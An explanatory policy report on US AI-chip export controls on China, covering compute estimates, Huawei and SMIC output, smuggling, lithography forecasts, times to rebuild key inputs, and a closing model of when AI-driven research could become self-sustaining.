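China has never faced a complete embargo. It could buy nearly full-strength chips for the first year of the controls and HBM for the first two, and it could rent computing power for the first four. The US government still licenses some H200 sales.

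### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it counts only what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips, which probably add another 3 percent.

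Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

By the customs estimate, the American lead is about sevenfold. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated a 31-fold lead in the computing power each country would add in 2026 if China got no American chips, legally or otherwise, and had to rely on its own factories. The customs figure is lower because it covers several years in which China bought foreign chips. Chips that earlier rules allowed or failed to stop account for much of the difference.

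### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Most of those Chinese-made chips would come from Huawei. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei alone would ship 805,000, according to The Decoder. Analysts disagreed partly because they didn't know how many foreign parts Huawei had stockpiled.

Some forecasts also count dies, the individual pieces of silicon, instead of finished chips, which often contain two dies. Bloomberg reported that Huawei could produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 (RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*). That would be enough for about 800,000 two-die chips, roughly half of the 1.5 million finished chips that Epoch AI now expects.

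Uncertainty about Huawei's chip output has had little effect on the comparison with Nvidia. In late 2025, McGuire treated Huawei making 800,000 chips that year as an extreme assumption, and it is now Epoch AI's central estimate. Even on his extreme assumptions, Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's current estimate of that share is slightly lower.

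Output in 2027 depends heavily on SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month that year. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of the size in Huawei's Ascend 950, and each chip needs two, so

chips per year = 80,000 × 12 × Huawei's share of wafers × 143 × share of dies that work ÷ 2

| Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced wafers | If 20% of dies work | If 40% of dies work |
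|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million chips | 2.7 million chips |
| 25% | 3.4 million chips | 6.9 million chips |

These shares are illustrative, because outsiders don't know either figure with any confidence. Plausible assumptions give a range from under 1.5 million chips to more than 6 million.

Huawei may not have enough memory to reach the higher estimates. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects in 2026, only 240,000 have Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 use slower memory.

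Huawei intended the chips with slower memory for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched. To write an answer, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so slow memory slows it down. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write enormous numbers of answers, so a shortage of HBM, the faster memory, holds back training as well as service to customers.

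Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. SMIC could make 6.9 million Ascend 950 processors, each with about half the processing power of an H100. Together they would amount to more than three times Huawei's estimated output, but most would have no Chinese HBM.

Memory should become less of a problem as the Chinese producer CXMT expands. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But by then Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Even in an optimistic case, with China's HBM capacity growing 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would produce at most 18 percent as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia may produce in 2028. The forecast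 assumes that China won't have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

### What got through

Huawei's sales so far are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do alone. Huawei used front companies to get TSMC to make at least 2 million Ascend dies, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 combined, so SemiAnalysis's figure would be enough for all of them even if each contained two dies. According to McGuire, SMIC may have made few or none of the chips Huawei was selling in 2025.

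Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 restrictions took effect, enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026, and TSMC stopped production for the front companies when it discovered the fraud. Huawei will therefore soon have to depend on Chinese parts and whatever it can smuggle, which will test the embargo more severely than the past four years did.

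Smuggled accelerators are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations described as missing or diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, it estimates the total at about 530,000. Its central assumption is that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. As a check, it multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the number of chips each seller handles, which gives about 700,000.

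Combining the two, they estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. China doesn't prohibit the resale of these chips, so sellers can advertise them openly.

Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for sales to China. Some of this mismatch is innocent, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. But the servers that reached China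 through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $400,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI accelerators.

Nanos and colleagues believe that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If those chips use power about as efficiently as OpenAI's, they are equivalent to roughly 1.3 million H100s. That is twice Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and it probably includes a year of smuggling that Epoch's estimate doesn't cover.

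Individual cases are much harder to establish. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth a total of only $13.4 million. One of the largest alleged cases involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say in its rule that any diversion took place. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that investigations in Singapore and the United States continue. Epoch AI considers it possible that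 none of the missing chips reached China.

These figures all exclude rented computing, which was generally legal. Suppliers have reacted quickly to the November rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, which leaves a large gap.

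### Why the models are so close

Analysts usually measure China's lag in AI by how long ago an American model first matched today's best Chinese one. By that measure, Chinese models have been three to fourteen months behind since 2023. Goujon and colleagues rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but only level with China in AI models. On a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model led by just 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, according to Stanford figures reproduced on the online dashboard *US vs China*. Such votes probably understate differences on the hardest tasks, which few users ask about.

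Critics of the embargo conclude that compute matters less than supporters thought. CSIS uses DeepSeek's R1 to argue that China can get comparable results with fewer resources.

But a lag of several months is about what a large gap in computing power should produce. The growth rates given earlier were fourfold a year for training compute and sixfold a year for gains from better methods. At those rates, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 7 months behind if it got every new method as soon as the leader did. With no new methods, it would need about 17 months to match the leader's current model. National totals are only a rough guide to how much compute one laboratory can use for a training run, but the small gap between models does not prove that compute is unimportant.

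Supporters of the embargo argue instead that leaks and distillation hid its effect. Smuggled chips alone can't explain much of China's progress. The same calculation suggests that losing a third of its computing power would have set China back only another 1.5 to 3.5 months. Legal purchases, rented chips and the outputs of American models may have helped more. If they did explain China's progress, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027, when the stockpiles are gone and renting is harder.

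The embargo may have hurt China's use of AI more than the quality of its models. Even if its researchers catch up, a country with a seventh of the compute can run only about a seventh as many copies of an equally good model. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. When McGuire wrote, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese counterparts, and he found no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

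Part of this difference would exist without an embargo, since Chinese companies often charge low prices or give their models away. But DeepSeek's researchers have repeatedly named compute as their main constraint. When McGuire wrote, the most recent example was a technical paper from December 2025. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. Chinese chips can evidently serve many customers before they can replace Nvidia's in frontier training, so the embargo could affect future models more than it has affected models so far.

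### Sell or deny

McGuire argues for denying China advanced chips because it would gain so much if controls were relaxed. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would get more computing power that year than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. IFP similarly concluded that selling China the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell that President Trump declined to approve, would cut the American lead in new computing power from 31-fold to less than fourfold.

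Opponents reply that denying China chips helps it in the long run by forcing it to build its own industry. The US government cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, yet by 2024 the company was selling products with advanced chips again, and one of its phones had 33 Chinese components and only 5 foreign ones. China's share of the world memory chip market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gained time but argues that they also created a rival system beyond Western influence. Nvidia argues that selling chips to China would keep it dependent.

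This argument is most convincing about software. Nvidia improves its software by working with developers who push its chips to their limits. Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips have to push Huawei's instead, and Huawei learns from them what to fix. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei's chips better than their specifications suggest, though Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

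But we can't tell how much of China's progress is due to the embargo. China set up its state chip fund in 2014, eight years before the embargo began, and in 2025 its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 even though the US was willing to sell it. If they did so to protect Huawei, American sales won't keep China dependent on American chips. McGuire thinks they were holding out for better chips. If so, China might accept some dependence, but only in return for the computing power the embargo is meant to deny it.

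CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI and the computing it requires, and only secondarily about semiconductors. China's success in making chips therefore also isn't the right test of the policy. China could make all its own phone chips and still be far behind in AI accelerators.

ICLE, a law and economics research center, notes that some critics of the embargo would sell China chips but withhold the machines that make them. This would take customers from Huawei while limiting how much it could produce. It would also give China the chips now, so the policy makes sense only if AI's greatest effects are many years away. ICLE quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term unless AI "does something in the short-term."

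### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

In its December 2026 study, Rhodium Group compared a looser policy with a stricter one. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies would rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington would enforce its limits on renting, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses. For each policy, Rhodium estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use from all sources.

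| US policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Both policies depend on Washington closing the unregulated routes, which it has struggled to do since 2022. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely.

Strict enforcement makes the most difference if Chinese factories struggle, raising the American lead from 5 times to 17 times. If they do well, it raises the lead only from 3 times to 5. If the critics are entirely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production take off while rental keeps it weak, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. On these figures, even then strict enforcement would not reduce the American lead by 2030. The self-reliance argument therefore depends on later years, when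 a China with a successful chip industry could keep expanding without American permission.

The range from 3 to 17 times is proportionally smaller in months. If new methods spread immediately, then at the growth rates used above, a country with a third of American compute would be about 4 months behind, and one with a seventeenth would be about 11 months behind. If adding compute were the only way to catch up, the delays would be about 10 and 25 months. Under either assumption, China could run almost six times as many copies of a model with a third of American compute as with a seventeenth.

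Computing power that China rents would also be less secure than computing power it owns. Rhodium Group's threefold gap is based on all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including chips in American-run data centers, and Washington could order those data centers to cut the companies off.

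## How long each input takes to rebuild

Rhodium's scenarios stop at 2030. The outcome after that depends largely on how soon China can mass-produce chips on its own machines. A chokepoint gives its holder control only from when the target's stockpiles run out until a replacement works at scale. A concentration index doesn't measure the length of that period. Gallium production and EUV lithography both score close to 10,000, yet other countries could recover gallium within a few years, while nobody expects a second maker of EUV machines soon.

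### Stockpiles, savings and other suppliers

A simple formula gives the length of control in months:

control = rebuild time − stock ÷ (1 − share covered)

The stock is measured in months of normal use. The share covered is the part of normal use that the target can meet from other suppliers or cut.

Suppose China stops selling magnet rare earths to a country that has a year's supply in stock and needs five years to get new mines, refineries and magnet factories working. With no other source, the country runs out after 12 months and goes without for the next 48. Japan cut its total rare-earth demand by 30 percent after China restricted exports in 2010, according to the International Energy Agency. A similar saving would stretch the stock to 12 ÷ 0.7, or about 17 months, and shorten the shortage to about 43. If other suppliers could also provide half of what the country used to buy, it would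 draw only a fifth of its normal use from the stock, which would then last the full 60 months until the new supply was ready.

Meeting the first 30 percent of its needs elsewhere thus gains the country five months, and meeting the next 50 percent gains it another 43. Stocks help a buyer most when it can already meet most of its needs elsewhere, much as a coercer's power rises steeply only near full control. Stocks are also cheap in this case. The IEA estimates that a one-year stockpile of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million.

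The calculation understates the target's difficulty because it assumes the savings begin on the first day. Redesigning a motor to use less dysprosium takes time, and a country with only a year's stock might run out before it finishes. The calculation can also overstate the difficulty, because a country that expects a cutoff can start rebuilding early, and each year of warning shortens the shortage by a year. China set up its main lithography company in 2002, long before the United States tried to stop it from buying foreign machines.

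### Forecasting from ASML's history

For the hardware view, the most important rebuild time is that of Chinese lithography. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), written with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. It bases the estimate on the only company that has done the whole job. To meet the study's standard, immersion DUV machines must be able to make chips of the 7-nanometer generation, China's most advanced at present, and EUV machines must be able to make chips at 5 nanometers or better.

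One of the paper's methods starts from the date China began and adds the time the world's chip industry needed. The first DUV research machine reached a factory in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometer production with immersion DUV in 2018. Adding those 30 years to 2002, when China's lithography company SMEE was founded, gives 2032 as the year China would reach the same point. Counting from the first commercial DUV machines that ASML and SMEE sold gives 2038. For EUV, the industry needed 23 years, from an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometer chips in 2020.

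The other method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model. Low and colleagues judge that a 2025 prototype from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, was about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of making 7-nanometer chips eight years later, and TSMC was using such machines commercially three years after that. Low and colleagues compare China's EUV prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

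| Machine | Estimate from the industry's history | Estimate from matching machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nanometers | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nanometers | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

Low and colleagues therefore use the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV as adjustable starting points for their forecast.

China has advantages that should make it faster than ASML was. ASML spent years making EUV light from xenon before it switched to tin droplets, and China can start with tin. It has also hired former ASML employees, and people in its EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them. China's latest state chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is among its targets. AI could help with simulation and with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, although engineers would still have to test materials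 and processes physically.

ASML had other advantages. It could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both already the best in their fields, and its largest customers invested in it to keep the EUV work going. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that even older DUV machines need. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's, so the domestic companies have had little chance to learn from production. Export controls weaken this last obstacle because a chipmaker that can't buy from ASML has to help a Chinese supplier improve.

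The forecast's main weakness is that elapsed time depends on demand as well as difficulty. Nobody was trying to make 7-nanometer chips in 1988, and the industry worked through many earlier generations before reaching them in 2018, whereas China knows exactly what it wants to copy. But the EUV comparison may be too generous to China. ASML's demonstration machines printed patterns on wafers, and one helped make a working test chip in 2008, but China's prototype had made no chips by August 2026.

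### The first Chinese immersion machines

Five weeks after the forecast appeared, news of Chinese immersion DUV machines cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion. The Information reported on July 27 that a state-backed company had begun making the machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. By July 30 the company had delivered its first five machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

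ASML installs about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Aishengna still imports many critical parts from Japan, and late deliveries have held its 2026 output to about five machines. Japan could presumably stop those deliveries. Neither Aishengna nor its customers has published how many wafers an hour the machine can print or how precisely it aligns one layer with the next. ASML's best immersion machines print 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nanometers.

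The deliveries hardly change the June forecast. The Financial Times had compared the Chinese design with an ASML machine from 2008 or 2009. If the machines delivered in 2026 match that one, and Chinese engineers then advance as fast as ASML did, they will reach the 7-nanometer milestones between 2032 and 2036.

UBS analysts are more optimistic about DUV. They expect China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but doubt that it will develop EUV within ten, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Yet they place China further back than Low and colleagues do, in a comparison quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. Both forecasts could be right, since they differ mostly because UBS is predicting when China will build many immersion machines, while Low and colleagues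 are predicting when factories will use them to make 7-nanometer chips commercially.

Production volume matters as much as the date. By Chiu's count, China uses 343 foreign DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need about 17 years to replace them. If the United States and its allies banned servicing and 5 percent of the foreign machines failed each year, 20 new ones a year would replace those lost, provided they were equally good. If 25 percent failed, China would lose 86 in the first year. Aishengna will have customers, because Chinese chipmakers adding capacity must now buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

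### Why a prototype is not a production machine

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said had 90 percent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The source delivers 15 watts, while ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600. Each wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a machine that prints 200 wafers an hour with ASML's source could print at most about five with this one. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, which would allow only about 33.

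A brighter light source would be only one part of a lithography machine. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* objected to media reports that had called another Chinese light source an EUV tool. The complete machine also needs mirrors that keep their shape as they heat up and a stage that positions each wafer to within nanometers.

A chip factory needs a machine that does all this quickly, with few defects, for months on end. Small errors add up because a chip has many layers. If 99 percent of chips survive each of 60 patterning steps, 55 percent work at the end, but if 97 percent survive each step, only 16 percent do. Engineers run thousands of wafers to find the causes of defects, which may lie in the lithography machine, the coating or a later etching step. The toolmaker and the chipmaker have to work together to identify the source. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described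 his company and ASML as "one team."

ASML took 13 years to go from its first demonstration machines to commercial EUV production in 2019, so Dylan Patel's prediction that China will have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030 is consistent with a forecast of commercial production in the late 2030s. The Chinese government wants its own prototype, in Shenzhen, to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML's machines entered commercial production 11 years after their first test chip. If China produces working chips in 2030, the same delay would put its commercial production in 2041.

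*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the publicity may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Announcements also help researchers attract state money. Wafers from a Chinese factory, with published speeds and defect rates, would be much better evidence of progress than announcements.

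### Chip and memory factories

A country that can buy the machines can build a leading-edge chip factory much sooner. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. It had the world's best process to copy and brought in experienced workers from Taiwan, but at first it still had to send the Arizona wafers to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

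Other companies have taken longer. In 2021, Samsung announced a plant in Taylor, Texas, that would start production in 2024, then postponed production to 2026. In January 2022, Intel announced one in Ohio that would start in 2025, then postponed it to 2030 or 2031. Both companies had trouble finding enough customers, so a government willing to pay for a factory without them might have finished sooner. But if the world lost Taiwan's factories, many governments would order the same chipmaking machines at once, and the Taiwanese engineers who helped in Arizona might be unable to leave Taiwan.

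High-bandwidth memory takes about as long. SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build a plant for it at Cheongju, South Korea, and planned to start production in 2026. Micron broke ground on a memory plant in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first wafers in 2027. Both companies are experienced and already have the technology. In February 2024, Samsung introduced a 12-layer version of HBM3E, the generation used in many current accelerators. It reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025.

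CXMT is the best guide to how long a newcomer would need. It was founded in 2016, sold its first ordinary memory chips in 2019 and was still making very little HBM at the end of 2025. It could buy foreign equipment for most of that time, so a company starting under today's restrictions would probably need longer.

### Mines, refineries and gallium

Mines take years to open even when geologists know where the ore is. Akimitsu cites an estimate of a decade or more from discovery to first production, including four to five years to build a mine at a known deposit. According to S&P Global figures reported by Crux Investor, mines of all kinds that opened between 2005 and 2023 took an average of 16.3 years, only 2.3 of them after construction began. For a known rare-earth deposit outside China, a reasonable estimate is about eight years, including three or four for studies and permits before construction.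 An emergency law could shorten permitting, but probably not construction.

Expanding an existing site is faster. MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, planned to start up a plant for separating heavy rare earths in mid-2026, and Serra Verde in Brazil hopes to produce more of them by the end of 2027, according to S&P Global.

New mines won't help much without refineries and magnet factories. Buyers outside China can wait several years for processing equipment. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for spreading a little dysprosium or terbium between the grains of metal in a magnet, which makes the magnet more resistant to heat. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that this equipment costs more than ten times as much outside China as in it. The agency expects existing producers outside China, including their planned expansions, to meet about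 half of the demand outside China for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, a quarter of the demand for refined ones and less than a fifth of the demand for magnets.

The United States could escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths sooner than its allies. Reuters' *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025) calculated from IEA data that domestic sources could meet about 95 percent of American demand by 2030, while China would still account for around 60 percent of world supply. The estimate assumes that every project opens on time, and it covers only four magnet metals, leaving out yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines. France's strategic minerals envoy thinks Western countries could substantially diversify their supply in three to five years, according to Miningmx's *West could diversify rare earths away from China within five years* (2026).

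Gallium is the easiest mineral to replace. Akimitsu cites research suggesting that existing bauxite and zinc plants could produce five times the world's current output if they recovered gallium. The Greek company Metlen announced a project in January 2025 and aims to make 50 tonnes a year by 2028, twice what the United States imported in 2025. Alcoa and its partners plan to start production in Western Australia at the end of 2026. These are company targets, so delays are likely. Chipmakers also need very pure gallium, and only one or two companies make the equipment to purify it.

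### How fast a new laboratory can reach the frontier

New companies have assembled researchers, know-how and data faster than anyone has built a chip factory. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 18 months after its founding. In February 2025, 23 months after Elon Musk founded xAI, the company's Grok 3 took first place on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. Anthropic took about 38 months, from early 2021 until Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the same leaderboard in March 2024.

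These companies had a head start. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already had thousands of Nvidia chips and a team that knew how to run them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Musk could hire from every leading laboratory and buy 100,000 Nvidia chips for a single site. A company under a chip embargo might find the people just as quickly and still have no chips to train models on.

Counting only successes also makes reaching the frontier look easier than it is. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in one round in 2023 and had access to thousands of Nvidia's best chips. In March 2024 it released a model that, by its own account, came close to GPT-4, which was already a year old. Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Germany's Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million of funding in 2023 and moved away from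 building large general models the next year. xAI's later record suggests that staying at the frontier is even harder than reaching it.

Know-how takes the least time to replace once a competitor has shown that a method works. DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Chinese models have generally been three to fourteen months behind. Public text takes months to collect. DeepSeek had 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model within a year and a half of its founding. Records of people at work take longer because a company first has to attract users. Cursor launched its programming tool in 2023 and released its own model about two and a half years later, in October 2025.

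### The inputs compared

The lithography estimates start at the end of 2026, because China is already working on both machines, while the other estimates start at the decision to build.

| Input | Time until a replacement works at scale | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 10 to 18 years | Weak on the date, since only ASML has done it; strong that it won't be soon |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nanometers | 5 to 12 years | Weak; UBS expects high-volume production of machines in 2 to 5 |
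| Leading-edge chip factory outside Taiwan | 4.5 to 9 years, if the machines are for sale | Good for the low end, which is a finished plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2 to 5 years for an existing maker, about 10 for a newcomer | Fair; one newcomer |
| Rare-earth mine | About 8 years at a known deposit, over a decade from discovery | Fair; mostly averages for other minerals |
| Gallium recovery | 1 to 3 years | Fair; company plans |
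| Grid power for a data center | 1 to 7 years in the United States, less with on-site turbines | Good |
| Researchers | 1.5 to 3 years for a new laboratory | Weak; a few successes |
| Know-how | 3 to 14 months | Fair; it mixes know-how with other inputs |
| Data | Months for public text, 2 to 3 years for user records | Weak; few cases |

A country can work on several inputs at once, so these times shouldn't simply be added together. But a chip factory can't open without lithography machines. A country that can't buy advanced chips or the machines to make them must therefore wait until it can build its own lithography machines, however quickly it builds the factory. Those machines may also be out of date by the time they are ready. A Chinese machine that reaches the 7-nanometer standard in 2035 would match what ASML sold in 2015.

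### What two years of control are worth

The value of a delay depends on what happens in AI while it lasts. If progress is gradual, a country that loses access to an input for two years falls up to two years behind and loses sales, then starts to catch up. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year, which is a factor of 36 over two years. If the country had learned those methods, it could then use a small fraction of the original hardware to match the model that led when the cutoff began.

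Two years of control could matter far more if they included a decisive advance, one that gave its owner a lead others could never close. If such an advance were certain to come within 20 years and equally likely in each year, two years of control would have a 10 percent chance of including it, and ten years would have a 50 percent chance. If it were certain to come within five years, again with equal odds each year, two years of control would have a 40 percent chance.

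Controls also have to start early enough to take effect before the decisive advance. If that advance came in 2028, a 2026 ban on new lithography machines might have reduced China's computing power only slightly by then, while withholding finished chips or rented computing would have reduced it much more. If it came in 2034, the ban on machines could matter most, because without it China might have had years to build factories.

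China's control over rare earths could weaken much sooner, at least against the United States. If the American projects open on schedule, China will lose most of its leverage over magnet metals around 2030, when Chinese chipmakers will probably still need foreign lithography machines. Until then, each country could seriously harm the other.

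## Which input binds when AI does the AI research

A two-year delay sets a country back further if AI advances faster during those years. Progress may well speed up, because AI systems are taking over some of the work of building AI. Rhodium Group describes this process, recursive self-improvement, as a spectrum. At one end, models write code and tune chips for their developers, as they have for years. At the other end, which no laboratory has reached, a model builds its successor without human help.

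### When chips do the researchers' work

A laboratory that wants more frontier researchers has to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few thousand people. If a model could do their job, the laboratory could get more research labor by buying chips to run more copies of it. Suppose the model uses 800 billion parameters for each token, as the largest American models reportedly do. Writing a token then takes about 1.6 trillion operations, two per parameter. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 20 percent of capacity could write 125 tokens a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, 29,000 such chips could run more than 70,000 copies day and night.

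People remain the scarce input until AI can do the whole job. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem. As AI improves, each chip does more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The second change matters more while people are the bottleneck. A laboratory might therefore pay its last indispensable researchers more than ever just before AI can replace them.

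When AI does most of the research, a laboratory has to divide its chips among running the AI researchers, running their experiments and training the final model. Experiments already take the largest share. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, according to a September 2026 study of self-improvement by Cunningham and colleagues. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it started at 1 percent or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much compute laboratories use to run AI for research.

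Data could also become the constraint. The same study cites an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of text and better training tasks. If AI can filter the text and write the tasks, developers can use more chips to ease a shortage of data. This works less well in fields where checking an answer requires a person or a physical experiment.

Every extra chip also needs electricity and a site. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI takes over research, a power shortage that now delays a company's products will also delay its discoveries.

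### The condition for self-sustaining progress

AI can speed up research without setting off runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stayed the same. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic model has two feedback loops.

In the first, existing methods affect how hard it is to find new ones. They usually make it harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In the second, which the paper calls the core feedback loop, better methods produce more capable models, and those models find better methods. The acceleration sustains itself if

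a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the pace of discovery, through the first loop alone, when methods improve by 1 percent. In the core loop, c is the percentage gain in capability when methods improve by 1 percent, and b is the percentage gain in the pace of discovery when models become 1 percent more capable.

The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate rises only if the pace of discovery increases faster than the quality of the methods. If the sum is 0.8, doubling the quality of the methods raises the pace of discovery 1.74-fold, so the growth rate falls by 13 percent. If the sum is 1.2, the pace rises 2.3-fold and the growth rate rises by 15 percent.

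To compare this condition with data, the researchers rewrite it as a product:

(growth of methods ÷ growth of research inputs) × (extra research per index point) × (index points from better methods) > 1

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first term is about 1, because the efficiency of methods and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so a tenfold improvement in methods adds about 15 points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point must make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised research productivity by 15 percent.

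Claude's score rose 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but seems to be getting stronger.

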